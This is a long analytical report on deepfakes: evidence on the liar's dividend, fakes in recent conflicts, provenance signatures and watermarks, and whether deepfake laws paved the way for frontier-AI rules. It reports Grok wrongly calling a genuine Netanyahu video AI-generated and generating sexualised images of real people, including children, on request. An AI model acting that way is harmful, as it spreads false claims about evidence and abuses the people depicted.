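An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), argues that existing AI can raise the probability of disasters with other causes. This argument doesn't depend on a breaking point. The paper borrows the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord, meaning something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

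The paper focuses on how AI affects information and the balance of power. For instance, countries that fear losing an AI race may cooperate less and neglect safety. The paper deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so its argument doesn't establish that AI raises the total risk.

As with rare attacks, the historical record might never show such an effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that distrust raised the chance of a nuclear war from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent a year. Over a century, the chance of at least one war would rise from about 9.5 to 10.4 per cent.

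### From a fake video to a failed response

Epistemic security is a society's ability to form reliable shared beliefs. People in such a society can disagree about how to respond to a flood, as long as they can establish that there is one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes two ways of losing this ability: credulity, when people believe convincing fakes, and cynicism, when they believe nothing, including true evidence. Courts, banks and newspapers could once treat some kinds of proof as reliable because forging them was expensive. Now these institutions have to spend more on checking, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax".

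The path from fakes to catastrophe has four steps:

1. Fakes make people doubt genuine evidence.
2. Their doubt grows into distrust of the institutions that check evidence.
3. Distrustful citizens and governments make worse collective decisions, or make them too late.
4. In an emergency, those decisions turn a survivable shock into a disaster.

### Who profits from doubt?

The phrase "liar's dividend" comes from Chesney and Citron. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains the theory that as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become, they are more easily persuaded by false claims that real recordings are fake. Warnings about deepfakes could therefore help liars. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow's *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) found that warnings didn't help people spot manipulated videos but did make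 them more likely to dismiss real ones.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the best test of the theory. In five experiments, 15,287 American adults learned about real scandals in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most participants read about the scandal, and others watched the video. The researchers invented two kinds of reply for the politicians. One appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and the other rallied supporters against the politician's opponents. The table shows how much the replies changed support compared with no reply, in standard deviations. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

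| False claim by the politician | Scandal reported in text | Scandal shown on video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | +0.17 | No significant effect in either experiment |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.21 | None in February 2021, +0.14 in November 2022 |

In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. That fell to 32 to 34 per cent among people who saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation. Opposition fell slightly even among supporters of the other party.

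The results for video are more reassuring, but they may be out of date. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, which might be why one kind of claim began to work. The November 2022 experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been more partisan. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports newer experimental evidence that politicians may be able to discredit genuine recordings by calling them fake.

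It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from deepfakes or "fake news". Schiff and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in support between politicians who claimed misinformation and those who simply denied the story. Politicians have long gained from lying about scandals, and calling a story misinformation may add little. A fact-check that rejected the false claim eliminated the gain in support.

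Fact-checks also help in the opposite case, when the scandal is invented. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025) found that fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whereas text-only fakes did not. Crudely edited videos did as much harm as deepfakes, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. People's trust in video therefore makes it harder for politicians to lie about real scandals, but it also makes forged videos more harmful.

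### Does doubt turn into distrust?

Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of misinformation to reduce trust in the media as well, but they found no significant change across four experiments. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but perhaps only because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporters were right. Only 23 to 33 per cent of participants trusted the media to begin with, so trust had little room to fall. Each participant also saw only one or two such claims, while the theory is about years of exposure to them.

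Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, did find that a deepfake of Barack Obama left British participants uncertain more often than it deceived them. The uncertain participants in turn had less trust in news on social media. This supports the second step in the chain, although being more careful about social media might be good judgement and is not the same as losing faith in courts or health agencies.

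A harder problem for the theory is that most of the decline in trust in the media came before deepfakes. According to Gallup, 72 per cent of Americans trusted the mass media in 1976 and only 32 per cent in 2016, the year before deepfakes appeared. The figure had fallen to 28 per cent by 2025, but this later decline has other plausible causes, such as political polarisation.

### Wars and crises in 2025 and 2026

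Fakes now circulate during almost every major conflict. In May 2025, while India and Pakistan were attacking each other, a doctored video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. During the war between Israel and Iran the following month, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views in total.

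In early 2026, millions of people saw AI-generated pictures and videos of the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and of shootings by federal agents in Minneapolis. *AI fakes on Minneapolis and Venezuela are spreading like wildfire* (Gooch, 2026) reports that such material spreads while journalists are still establishing the facts. The White House added to the confusion by publishing a photograph altered to make an arrested activist appear to be crying.

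People also doubted real recordings. On 12 March 2026, during another war with Iran, Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu appeared in a video. Some viewers claimed that a blurry frame showed six fingers on one hand, and concluded that the video was fake and Netanyahu was dead. Fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users the footage was AI-generated anyway, and that people were just as suspicious of later videos from Netanyahu's team. *Israel-Iran-US Conflict* (Chandra, 2026) quotes an editor as saying that the public believed none of them. That is probably an exaggeration, since nobody seems to have polled the public and doubters are more likely to post.

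People can reject a real video without a politician telling them to. After federal agents killed a nurse, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis in January 2026, journalists published footage of an earlier confrontation in which Pretti kicked a government vehicle. The BBC, the Associated Press and Pretti's family helped confirm that the footage was real. *“That's AI” (It Isn't)* recounts that some people still dismissed it as AI-generated, believing they were fighting misinformation.

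Officials can also use fakes as a vague excuse. In October 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, blamed foreign politicians for spreading AI-generated images of riots. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't identify the images. Some may well have been fake, but without details nobody could check, and the accusation could make people doubt genuine footage of the violence.

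Events in Minneapolis also provide the best evidence that people can still use recordings to challenge official accounts. WITNESS's *It's getting harder, but not impossible, to film, verify, and preserve* (2026) describes how bystanders' videos contradicted official statements and forced politicians to respond. This happened even though somebody circulated an AI-enhanced picture of Pretti's killing, which others used to discredit the real footage. WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video as evidence, has no reason to play down the danger.

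Counting fakes can't show how much damage they do. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found that 71 of the 112 cases it examined concerned politics, including fake announcements of government policies attributed to the prime minister of the day. The cases come from fact-checkers, who choose what to investigate, so they may not be representative. None of the episodes from 2025 and 2026 shows a government or an army making a worse decision because of a fake.

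### Distrust in an emergency

The third and fourth steps have better support than the second, although the evidence is not about deepfakes. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, found fewer infections where people had more trust in their government and in one another. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40 per cent.

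Countries with high trust also differ in wealth, geography and how well their governments work, so it is hard to isolate the effect of trust. People may also go on trusting their neighbours after seeing many fake videos. Still, distrust could plausibly cause harm. During an outbreak, people who think hospital footage is staged have less reason to stay at home, and officials who expect nobody to believe them may delay a warning.

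### A nuclear crisis

In the most alarming version of the argument, a fake starts a nuclear war. A partial precedent occurred without AI in December 2016. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was false, and nothing followed. An article on an obscure website was enough to provoke Asif's reply, so a fake's realism may not matter most.

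For a fake to cause a nuclear launch, several things would have to go wrong in the same crisis:

1. The fake appears when leaders already fear an attack.
2. It reaches a leader before anybody checks it, or the people who check it make a mistake.
3. Satellites, radar and intercepted messages fail to contradict it in time.
4. The leader can't reach the other side, or doesn't believe its denial.
5. The leader chooses to launch instead of waiting or responding with conventional weapons.

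In 1979, software for a training exercise made American warning screens show a huge Soviet missile attack. Officers checked satellite and radar data, found no missiles, and ended the alert.

Nobody knows how likely each of the five failures is. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all five would happen in one crisis out of 100,000. But they are unlikely to be independent. A leader who is already convinced of the enemy's treachery will put more weight on a fake, discount the denial and feel pressure to act first. If believing the fake raised the chance of each of the last three failures to one in two, all five would happen in one crisis out of 800.

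Distrust could do damage even if no leader believed a fake. Suppose a missile strays across a border by accident and the government responsible publishes genuine footage to prove it. If the other side dismisses the footage as AI, it loses a reason to hold back. Fake pictures of atrocities could also increase public pressure for a conventional strike, which might then escalate. These indirect routes require fewer failures than a scenario in which a leader launches missiles because of a video, and they better fit Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's idea of a risk factor.

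### The case against alarm

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. People who want false stories can already find more than they could ever read, so a larger supply changes little. Better quality also changes little, because liars could already make their material look credible, and personalised messages still have to reach people and persuade them. AI-generated items make up a tiny share of the content that platforms flag as misleading, which fits this view.

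The strongest reply is that this argument is mostly about whether people believe fakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts evidence that fabricated stories persuade few voters and mostly reach people who already agree with them, but holds that the harm comes from fakes giving people an excuse to reject what is real. The rumour about the Netanyahu video, for example, could spread without anyone believing a fake.

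Sceptics can also point out that distrust has older causes. A defender of the accumulative hypothesis can answer that AI need not be the only cause, and that a further loss of trust is more dangerous to a society that already has little. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Without a measured threshold, a calm decade could mean that society is resilient or that it is slowly getting weaker. In reply to a similar complaint, Kasirzadeh argues that complexity is a reason to monitor how harms interact, for instance with computer simulations. Until somebody does this and makes predictions that could fail, the hypothesis justifies collecting data but is a poor basis for estimating the probability of collapse.

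### How provenance records work

If the main harm is doubt about real evidence, it makes sense to help people prove that their recordings are real. One way is to attach a provenance record to a file, which is a log of where the file came from and how it has been edited. The best-known standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which WITNESS has worked with.

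When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it computes a short code, called a hash, from the image data. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash. The camera then signs the hash and details such as the time with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging one requires the secret key. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change, so a viewer can see that somebody cropped a photograph or used AI to alter the sky.

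A signed provenance record can show that a file hasn't changed since a particular device signed it. It can't show that the scene was genuine, since somebody could point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake. A false caption can also mislead people about an authentic picture. Records often disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads a file to a platform that strips them out. In 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer tricked one of its cameras into signing an image it hadn't taken.

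Signatures also change how people should judge recordings without them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the liar's dividend as a calculation: it is the probability that a sensible viewer gives to a genuine recording being fake. Suppose that 90 of every 100 damaging recordings of politicians are real and 10 are fake, and that none of the fakes carries a valid signature. (The numbers are again invented.)

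| Share of real recordings with a signature | Unsigned real recordings | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned recording is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10 per cent |
| Half | 45 | 10 | 18 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 18 | 10 | 36 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 4.5 | 10 | 69 per cent |

The liar's dividend is the benefit of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. A politician gets no such benefit with a signed recording, because they can't plausibly deny it, but the benefit grows for unsigned recordings as signing becomes more common.

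### What watermarks can and cannot do

A watermark marks content as made by AI. For an image, the generator can add a faint pattern that people don't notice but a detector recognises. For text, the software can use a secret rule to split the vocabulary in half before each word, and then favour words from one half. In a 200-word passage by a person who doesn't know the rule, about 100 words will come from the favoured half. If 140 do, the probability that this happened by chance is less than one in ten million, so the text almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

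A detected watermark is strong evidence that AI produced a text, but its absence shows very little. Rewriting a passage with another program can erase the pattern, a short message contains too few words for the test, and a criminal can use an open-weight model without a watermark. Bengio and colleagues mention that a company could also log everything its models produce and compare suspicious files with the log. This is hard to do at scale, people can evade it, and it requires the company to store what users make. Combining several of these methods works better than relying on one.

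Research on persuasion found that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports that this held in an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, even though most of them believed the labels. This makes sense, because an argument can be good or bad whoever wrote it. Labels are more useful when it matters where the message came from, as with a supposed recording of a general announcing a retreat.

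Neither method does much for people who film abuse on an old phone. Their recordings would carry no signature, and if most other recordings did, a government could cite the missing signature as a reason to dismiss them. Some witnesses would not want to attach records of time and place, which could help the police find them. Such witnesses would still depend on older kinds of corroboration, like the second video of Pretti's earlier confrontation, which a Minneapolis lawyer happened to film.

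## Is regulating deepfakes a first step toward regulating advanced AI?

Signed recordings and watermarks help people tell real pictures from fake ones once the fakes exist. Some people want laws that apply earlier, making the companies that build and supply deepfake technology legally responsible for what it does. In early 2024, some of the most vocal supporters of this approach were mainly worried about human extinction, and they hoped a deepfake law would be a first step toward controlling far more capable AI systems.

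Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have since passed several deepfake laws, and a few put duties on developers of AI tools. There is little evidence that these laws led to rules for the most capable models. The European Union adopted rules for those models before it banned "undressing" tools.

### Why start with deepfakes?

Connor Leahy of Conjecture went to Davos in January 2024 to speak on a panel about deepfakes. In a TIME interview that month, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, he described deepfakes and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could match or outdo people at most mental work) as examples of "problems of this shape". In both cases, he argued, a powerful digital tool spreads to more and more people, who can do more harm with it and have worse accidents. Punishing only the people who cause the harm isn't enough, in his view, so a society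 has to act on everybody who builds, distributes or hosts the tool.

Leahy proposed that anyone who develops or supplies a system that can make deepfakes should be liable for the harm and might face criminal charges. The interviewer objected that nobody can tell from a picture which system made it. Leahy answered that the law doesn't have to catch every offender, because the risk of a penalty is enough to change what developers do. In a hypothetical case, a company would earn $2 million by releasing a careless face-swapping tool but have a one in ten chance of a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the release would lose money on average, even though nine in ten such companies would escape the penalty.

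Leahy drew a comparison with child sexual abuse material, where the law punishes people who produce, distribute, host or view it. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, since nobody prosecutes camera makers. Leahy would have to argue that AI developers have more control than camera makers over what their customers produce, which is clearly true for hosted models.

The argument combines a legal claim, that deepfakes and advanced AI need the same kind of law, with a political claim, that regulation should start with deepfakes because nearly everyone dislikes them. Leahy called a ban on deepfakes "a very politically popular position". For AGI, however, Leahy proposed an international agreement not to run AI experiments above a certain amount of computing power. Leahy described both proposals as first steps rather than long-term solutions, and worried about laws that "have symbolic value" and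 do nothing.

### The campaign and the letter

ControlAI, an AI policy non-profit, campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Gabriel Alfour advises ControlAI and co-founded Conjecture with Leahy in 2022.

*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) sets out the policy behind ControlAI's campaign. It describes a chain with four links: a developer trains a model, a provider offers it to users (sometimes after modifying it to make better deepfakes), a compute provider rents out the computers, and somebody makes the deepfake. Miotti and Wasil thought rules would work best near the start of the chain, because there are few companies there and billions of possible users at the end.

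Under their proposal, making or spreading a deepfake would be a crime. Developers would have to show that their models had safeguards against producing sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, that users couldn't easily remove those safeguards, and that the training data contained no illegal material. Providers and compute companies would have to watch for abuse and cut off abusers, much as banks must check their customers and report suspicious payments. A company would be liable for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable steps. This is milder than the standard Leahy described to TIME, which sounded more like liability for any harm the system caused.

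The paper cites a good precedent for building limits into a product. Manufacturers of GPS chips must make them stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons. But a GPS chip is hard to alter, while people who download an image model can retrain it. Miotti and Wasil accepted that their plan would therefore have to restrict access. Discussing a fake call in Joe Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay home, they wrote that under their rules malicious users could reach deepfake technology only through a provider's servers. Developers could hardly keep publishing the weights of capable image and voice models under such a rule. That would be a much bigger change than the phrase "ban deepfakes" suggests, and it is the part of the plan that matters most for advanced AI.

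In their conclusion, they called deepfakes "one of the first clear instances" of fast progress in AI threatening individuals and society, and argued that a deepfake law could put in place safeguards against later threats. ControlAI's public appeal, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), asked for much the same rules but did not mention extinction. It cited a British poll in which 86 per cent supported a ban on deepfakes and 5 per cent opposed it.

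An open letter with the same title appeared in February 2024. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised it. It asked governments to criminalise all deepfake child pornography, to punish anyone who knowingly makes harmful deepfakes or helps them spread, and to require AI companies to prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes. Tong, reporting for Reuters, counted more than 400 signatories from academia, entertainment and politics. They included Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, the psychologist Steven Pinker, two former presidents of Estonia, and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The letter did attract people who would not have signed a warning about extinction, since Pinker is a well-known sceptic about AI doom.

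ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 British legislators publicly endorsed the group's policy, and that most of the organisations in its coalition came from outside the field of AI risk. The campaign succeeded at building a coalition, but neither of the bills ControlAI drafted for Britain and the United States became law.

### How campaigners judged the strategy

ControlAI moved on in March 2025 and has since campaigned directly against superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity combined. Alfour defended the change in February 2026 in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Experts had told ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and that it should focus on current issues. Alfour wrote that they were wrong. In just over a year, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about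 extinction risk, and 112 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

Alfour also said that ControlAI had run its early campaigns, of which the one on deepfakes was the third, "to get things going funding-wise". People may still have believed the first-step argument, but ControlAI, which took it furthest, also needed the work for other reasons, and dropped that work when it had the money to do something else.

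The deepfake campaign gained 64 legislators in six or seven months, or about nine or ten a month, and the later campaign gained 112 in little more than a year, or about nine a month. If deepfakes were a much easier subject for politicians, one would expect a bigger difference. The comparison is rough, because ControlAI had more experience by 2025, ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and the later statement involved a less detailed commitment than a policy covering every company in the chain.

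Signatures are a weak measure. One critic in the comments counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories, then searched for what five of them had said about AI. One had given a speech about superintelligence. For the others, the critic found either nothing or remarks on other subjects, such as deepfakes, sexualised images from the chatbot Grok, and data centres. Five people are too few to prove much, but it looks as though a legislator can sign a statement about extinction and still spend most of their effort on deepfakes.

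The same critic was glad that ControlAI had stopped focusing on deepfakes, saying that campaigns on current issues often lead people to spread fear dishonestly. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called ControlAI's deepfake campaign misleading and accused it of choosing extreme statistics. Habryka also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mainly wanted to slow AI down, and argued that if AI posed no extinction risk, deepfakes would not justify regulating it heavily. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anybody, pointed to the harm of fraud and of pornography made without consent, and asked Habryka to write out the cost-benefit case, which Habryka did not do in that exchange.

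Habryka was right about the statistics. ControlAI and its policy paper both reported that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000 per cent from 2022 to 2023, without giving the number of cases. The figure comes from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. The charge of bad faith is much harder to support, at least against Leahy, who explained the strategy to a magazine with millions of readers. Still, someone who joined after reading only ControlAI's appeal might have been surprised to learn what its organisers feared most.

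Some people think the opposite mistake is worse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people focused on existential risk sounded the alarm before they had built a broadly appealing coalition. Survey experiments can test whether worry about present harms increases or reduces worry about future ones, and the laws that legislators have passed provide a separate test.

### Laws for people who publish and sites that host

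The main American law on sexual deepfakes is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. According to Thakker (2026), in *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry*, the act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal requirement, which took full effect in May 2026. That month the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America.

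The TAKE IT DOWN Act treats real and fake images alike. It belongs with older laws against sharing a former partner's private pictures and has little to do with how developers build AI. The developer of a nudify app that only sends the picture back to the customer seems to fall outside both parts of the act. The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) puts downloads of such apps at 483 million by April 2026.

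Removing images is also a slow remedy when AI can produce them in bulk. Platforms find copies of a reported image by its digital fingerprint, but Thakker points out that AI can make thousands of altered versions, each of which may need its own request. She also worries that, because the act does not require anyone to verify a request, a stranger could use false reports to remove a sex worker's lawful pictures.

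American regulators considered a rule that could have covered the makers of voice-cloning software, but decided against it. The FTC already bans impersonating businesses and government agencies, and had proposed extending the ban to anyone who supplied goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that customers would use them for impersonation. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Public Comment On Whether To Update Rule On Impersonation* (2026) reports that the agency dropped the proposal in December 2024 after commenters called it too broad. In September 2026 it asked for comments on the narrower question of whether platforms should be held responsible for advertising tools that help scammers find victims.

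The Take It Down Act did not lead to a wave of federal laws. National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026) reports that both chambers of Congress considered bills to protect minors online in 2026 and enacted none of them.

### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X had Grok undress people in photographs. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is built into X. Users needed only a picture and a few words. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

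The case should have been easy for regulators because the developer hosted the model, could see every request and could have refused. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. X said that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This response was close to what Leahy had predicted of companies that profit from deepfakes.

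Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the 2023 Online Safety Act. It can fine X up to 10 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue. In October Ofcom said it had finished gathering most of its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken its duties. The questions it listed concern X as a host of other people's posts. They cover how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X handled the reports, but not whether xAI should have released an image tool that undressed people.

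Miotti and Wasil had identified this gap two years earlier. They praised the Online Safety Act for putting duties on social media companies, but noted that it had no rules for model developers and providers, so fakes could spread widely before anyone removed them. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised pictures on request, even when users said the person had not agreed.

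The EU also started with its platform rules. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk. The European Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new laws when it has not enforced the Digital Services Act.

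### Bans on the tools

EU lawmakers passed a new law even though the EU already had rules that applied to deepfakes. According to Euronews (2026), the EU had until 2026 mainly treated deepfakes as a content, privacy and transparency issue, and no single law prohibited tools for making fake nudes. From August 2026, the AI Act required developers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content and professional users to label deepfakes, but labels do little to help a woman depicted in a fake nude.

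Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, drew the same conclusion. She says in the Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* that removing content after the harm, or being open about it, is far from enough, and that the act therefore bans the tools. Her position is close to Leahy's argument about the supply chain, and as an official she has the power to act on it.

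The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out two cases in which a provider may not offer a system:

1. The provider intends the system to make intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
2. The provider has no such intention, but these images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

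The second case closes a loophole that Miotti and Wasil had criticized in a British bill, which might have required prosecutors to prove that a company intended its tool for abuse. A developer can no longer defend itself by saying that it only meant the tool for ordinary photo editing. The regulation gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. The safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that don't involve significant technical changes to the system.

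The wording is softer for open-weight models. If people circumvent a safeguard, the developer has to correct it only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system. That is realistic for models that people have already downloaded, but it leaves room for the variants that account for much of the abuse. Anyone who uses a system professionally to make such images also breaks the ban. The AI Act doesn't cover purely personal use, so criminal law has to deal with private users. Companies that only rent out computers have no duty under the ban.

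Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

On the first afternoon of the EU's ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too soon to judge the law. The Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta requests for information about how they keep such apps off their services, and regulators can reach these companies more easily than anonymous websites.

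Minnesota passed a similar ban in May 2026, by 197 votes to 1 across the two chambers. It bars any site or app from letting users make realistic fake nudes of an identifiable person, and it made Minnesota the first US state to ban the technology outright, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps*. xAI sued in July, a few days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad restriction on free speech and said a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion, which works out to $500,000 an image.

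Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for Grok or nudify apps, thinks the law is badly drafted and pretty clearly unconstitutional. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that a state is not powerless against the tools that let these images multiply. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested it was in no hurry. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

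A law can have an effect before anyone wins in court. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling. But CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court has sided with xAI and put the law on hold, apparently after 7 September, when it was still in force. Miotti and Wasil expected exceptions like those in copyright and defamation law to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts may not agree, and if they reject liability for tools that make fake nudes, developers of other AI systems will cite the ruling.

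### Rules for the most capable models

Europe and California have both written rules for the developers of the most capable models, and neither set started from deepfakes.

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models and extra duties for those that pose "systemic" risks. Developers of those models must address large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, the day the labelling rules began to apply.

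California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own plan or failing to report, but the law doesn't make the developer pay for a disaster.

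The table sets these laws beside the ones on deepfakes.

| Law | Who must act | What a model's developer must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act (Britain) | Platforms | Nothing, unless it also runs a platform | Passed October 2023 |
| Take It Down Act (US) | People who publish intimate images, platforms | Nothing, unless it also runs a platform | Passed May 2025, fully in effect May 2026 |
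| Labelling rules (EU) | Developers, and professional users who publish deepfakes | Mark AI-generated output | Applied from August 2026 |
| Nudification ban (EU) | Providers and professional users | Add reasonable safeguards or keep the system off the market | Applied from December 2026 |
| Nudification ban (Minnesota) | Sites and apps that offer the tools | Stop users making such images | Took effect August 2026, later put on hold |
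| Rules for models with systemic risk (EU) | Developers of the most capable models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Agreed December 2023, enforced from August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most capable models | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | Passed September 2025, in effect January 2026 |

Deepfake laws and the rules for the most capable models often cover different companies. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. Stable Diffusion needed a tiny fraction of either. A small developer of a nudify app could therefore break deepfake laws and have no duties under the other rules. Google or OpenAI may come under both.

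### Did one lead to the other?

None of the rules in the table began as a duty on deepfakes that lawmakers later extended to advanced AI. In Europe, the rules for advanced AI came first. Negotiators agreed on the special rules for powerful models in December 2023, just as ControlAI was beginning its campaign on deepfakes after spending the previous weeks opposing exemptions from those rules. Two and a half years later, lawmakers added the nudification ban to an existing list of prohibited practices, with existing fines, and gave part of the enforcement to the AI Office, the Commission body that also supervises the most capable models.

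Outrage over Grok prompted the ban, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. The ban was part of a package that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The package also delayed the duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, by up to 16 months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Parliament's negotiator Michael McNamara presented the delay and the ban as parts of one bargain. The EU therefore restricted deepfakes while loosening other AI rules, although it did not postpone the rules for the most capable models.

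California's record also fits the claim poorly. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on election and sexual deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that didn't. SB 53 became law a year later. Its much lighter requirements are a more obvious reason for its success than the possibility that the deepfake laws had made regulating AI seem normal. If the laws did have that effect, it came too late for SB 1047.

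ControlAI recruited its 64 legislators in Britain, and in its 2026 statement the campaign was still asking the government to deliver the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful AI systems.

The early campaigns may still have had an effect. Lawmakers who learned about AI from deepfakes may have been more willing to listen later, and that influence would be hard to detect from the dates of laws. Leahy was certainly right that regulating deepfakes is popular, as the vote in Minnesota shows, but that popularity hasn't carried over to regulating advanced AI.

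### Does the legal method carry over?

Developers have become liable in one limited sense. In the EU, a company that offers an image generator without reasonable safeguards now risks a higher maximum fine than developers who break the rules on the most capable models, who face up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. Nothing in the table creates the full chain of liability that Leahy and ControlAI wanted, which would include compute companies and make developers pay damages to victims of every kind of harmful deepfake.

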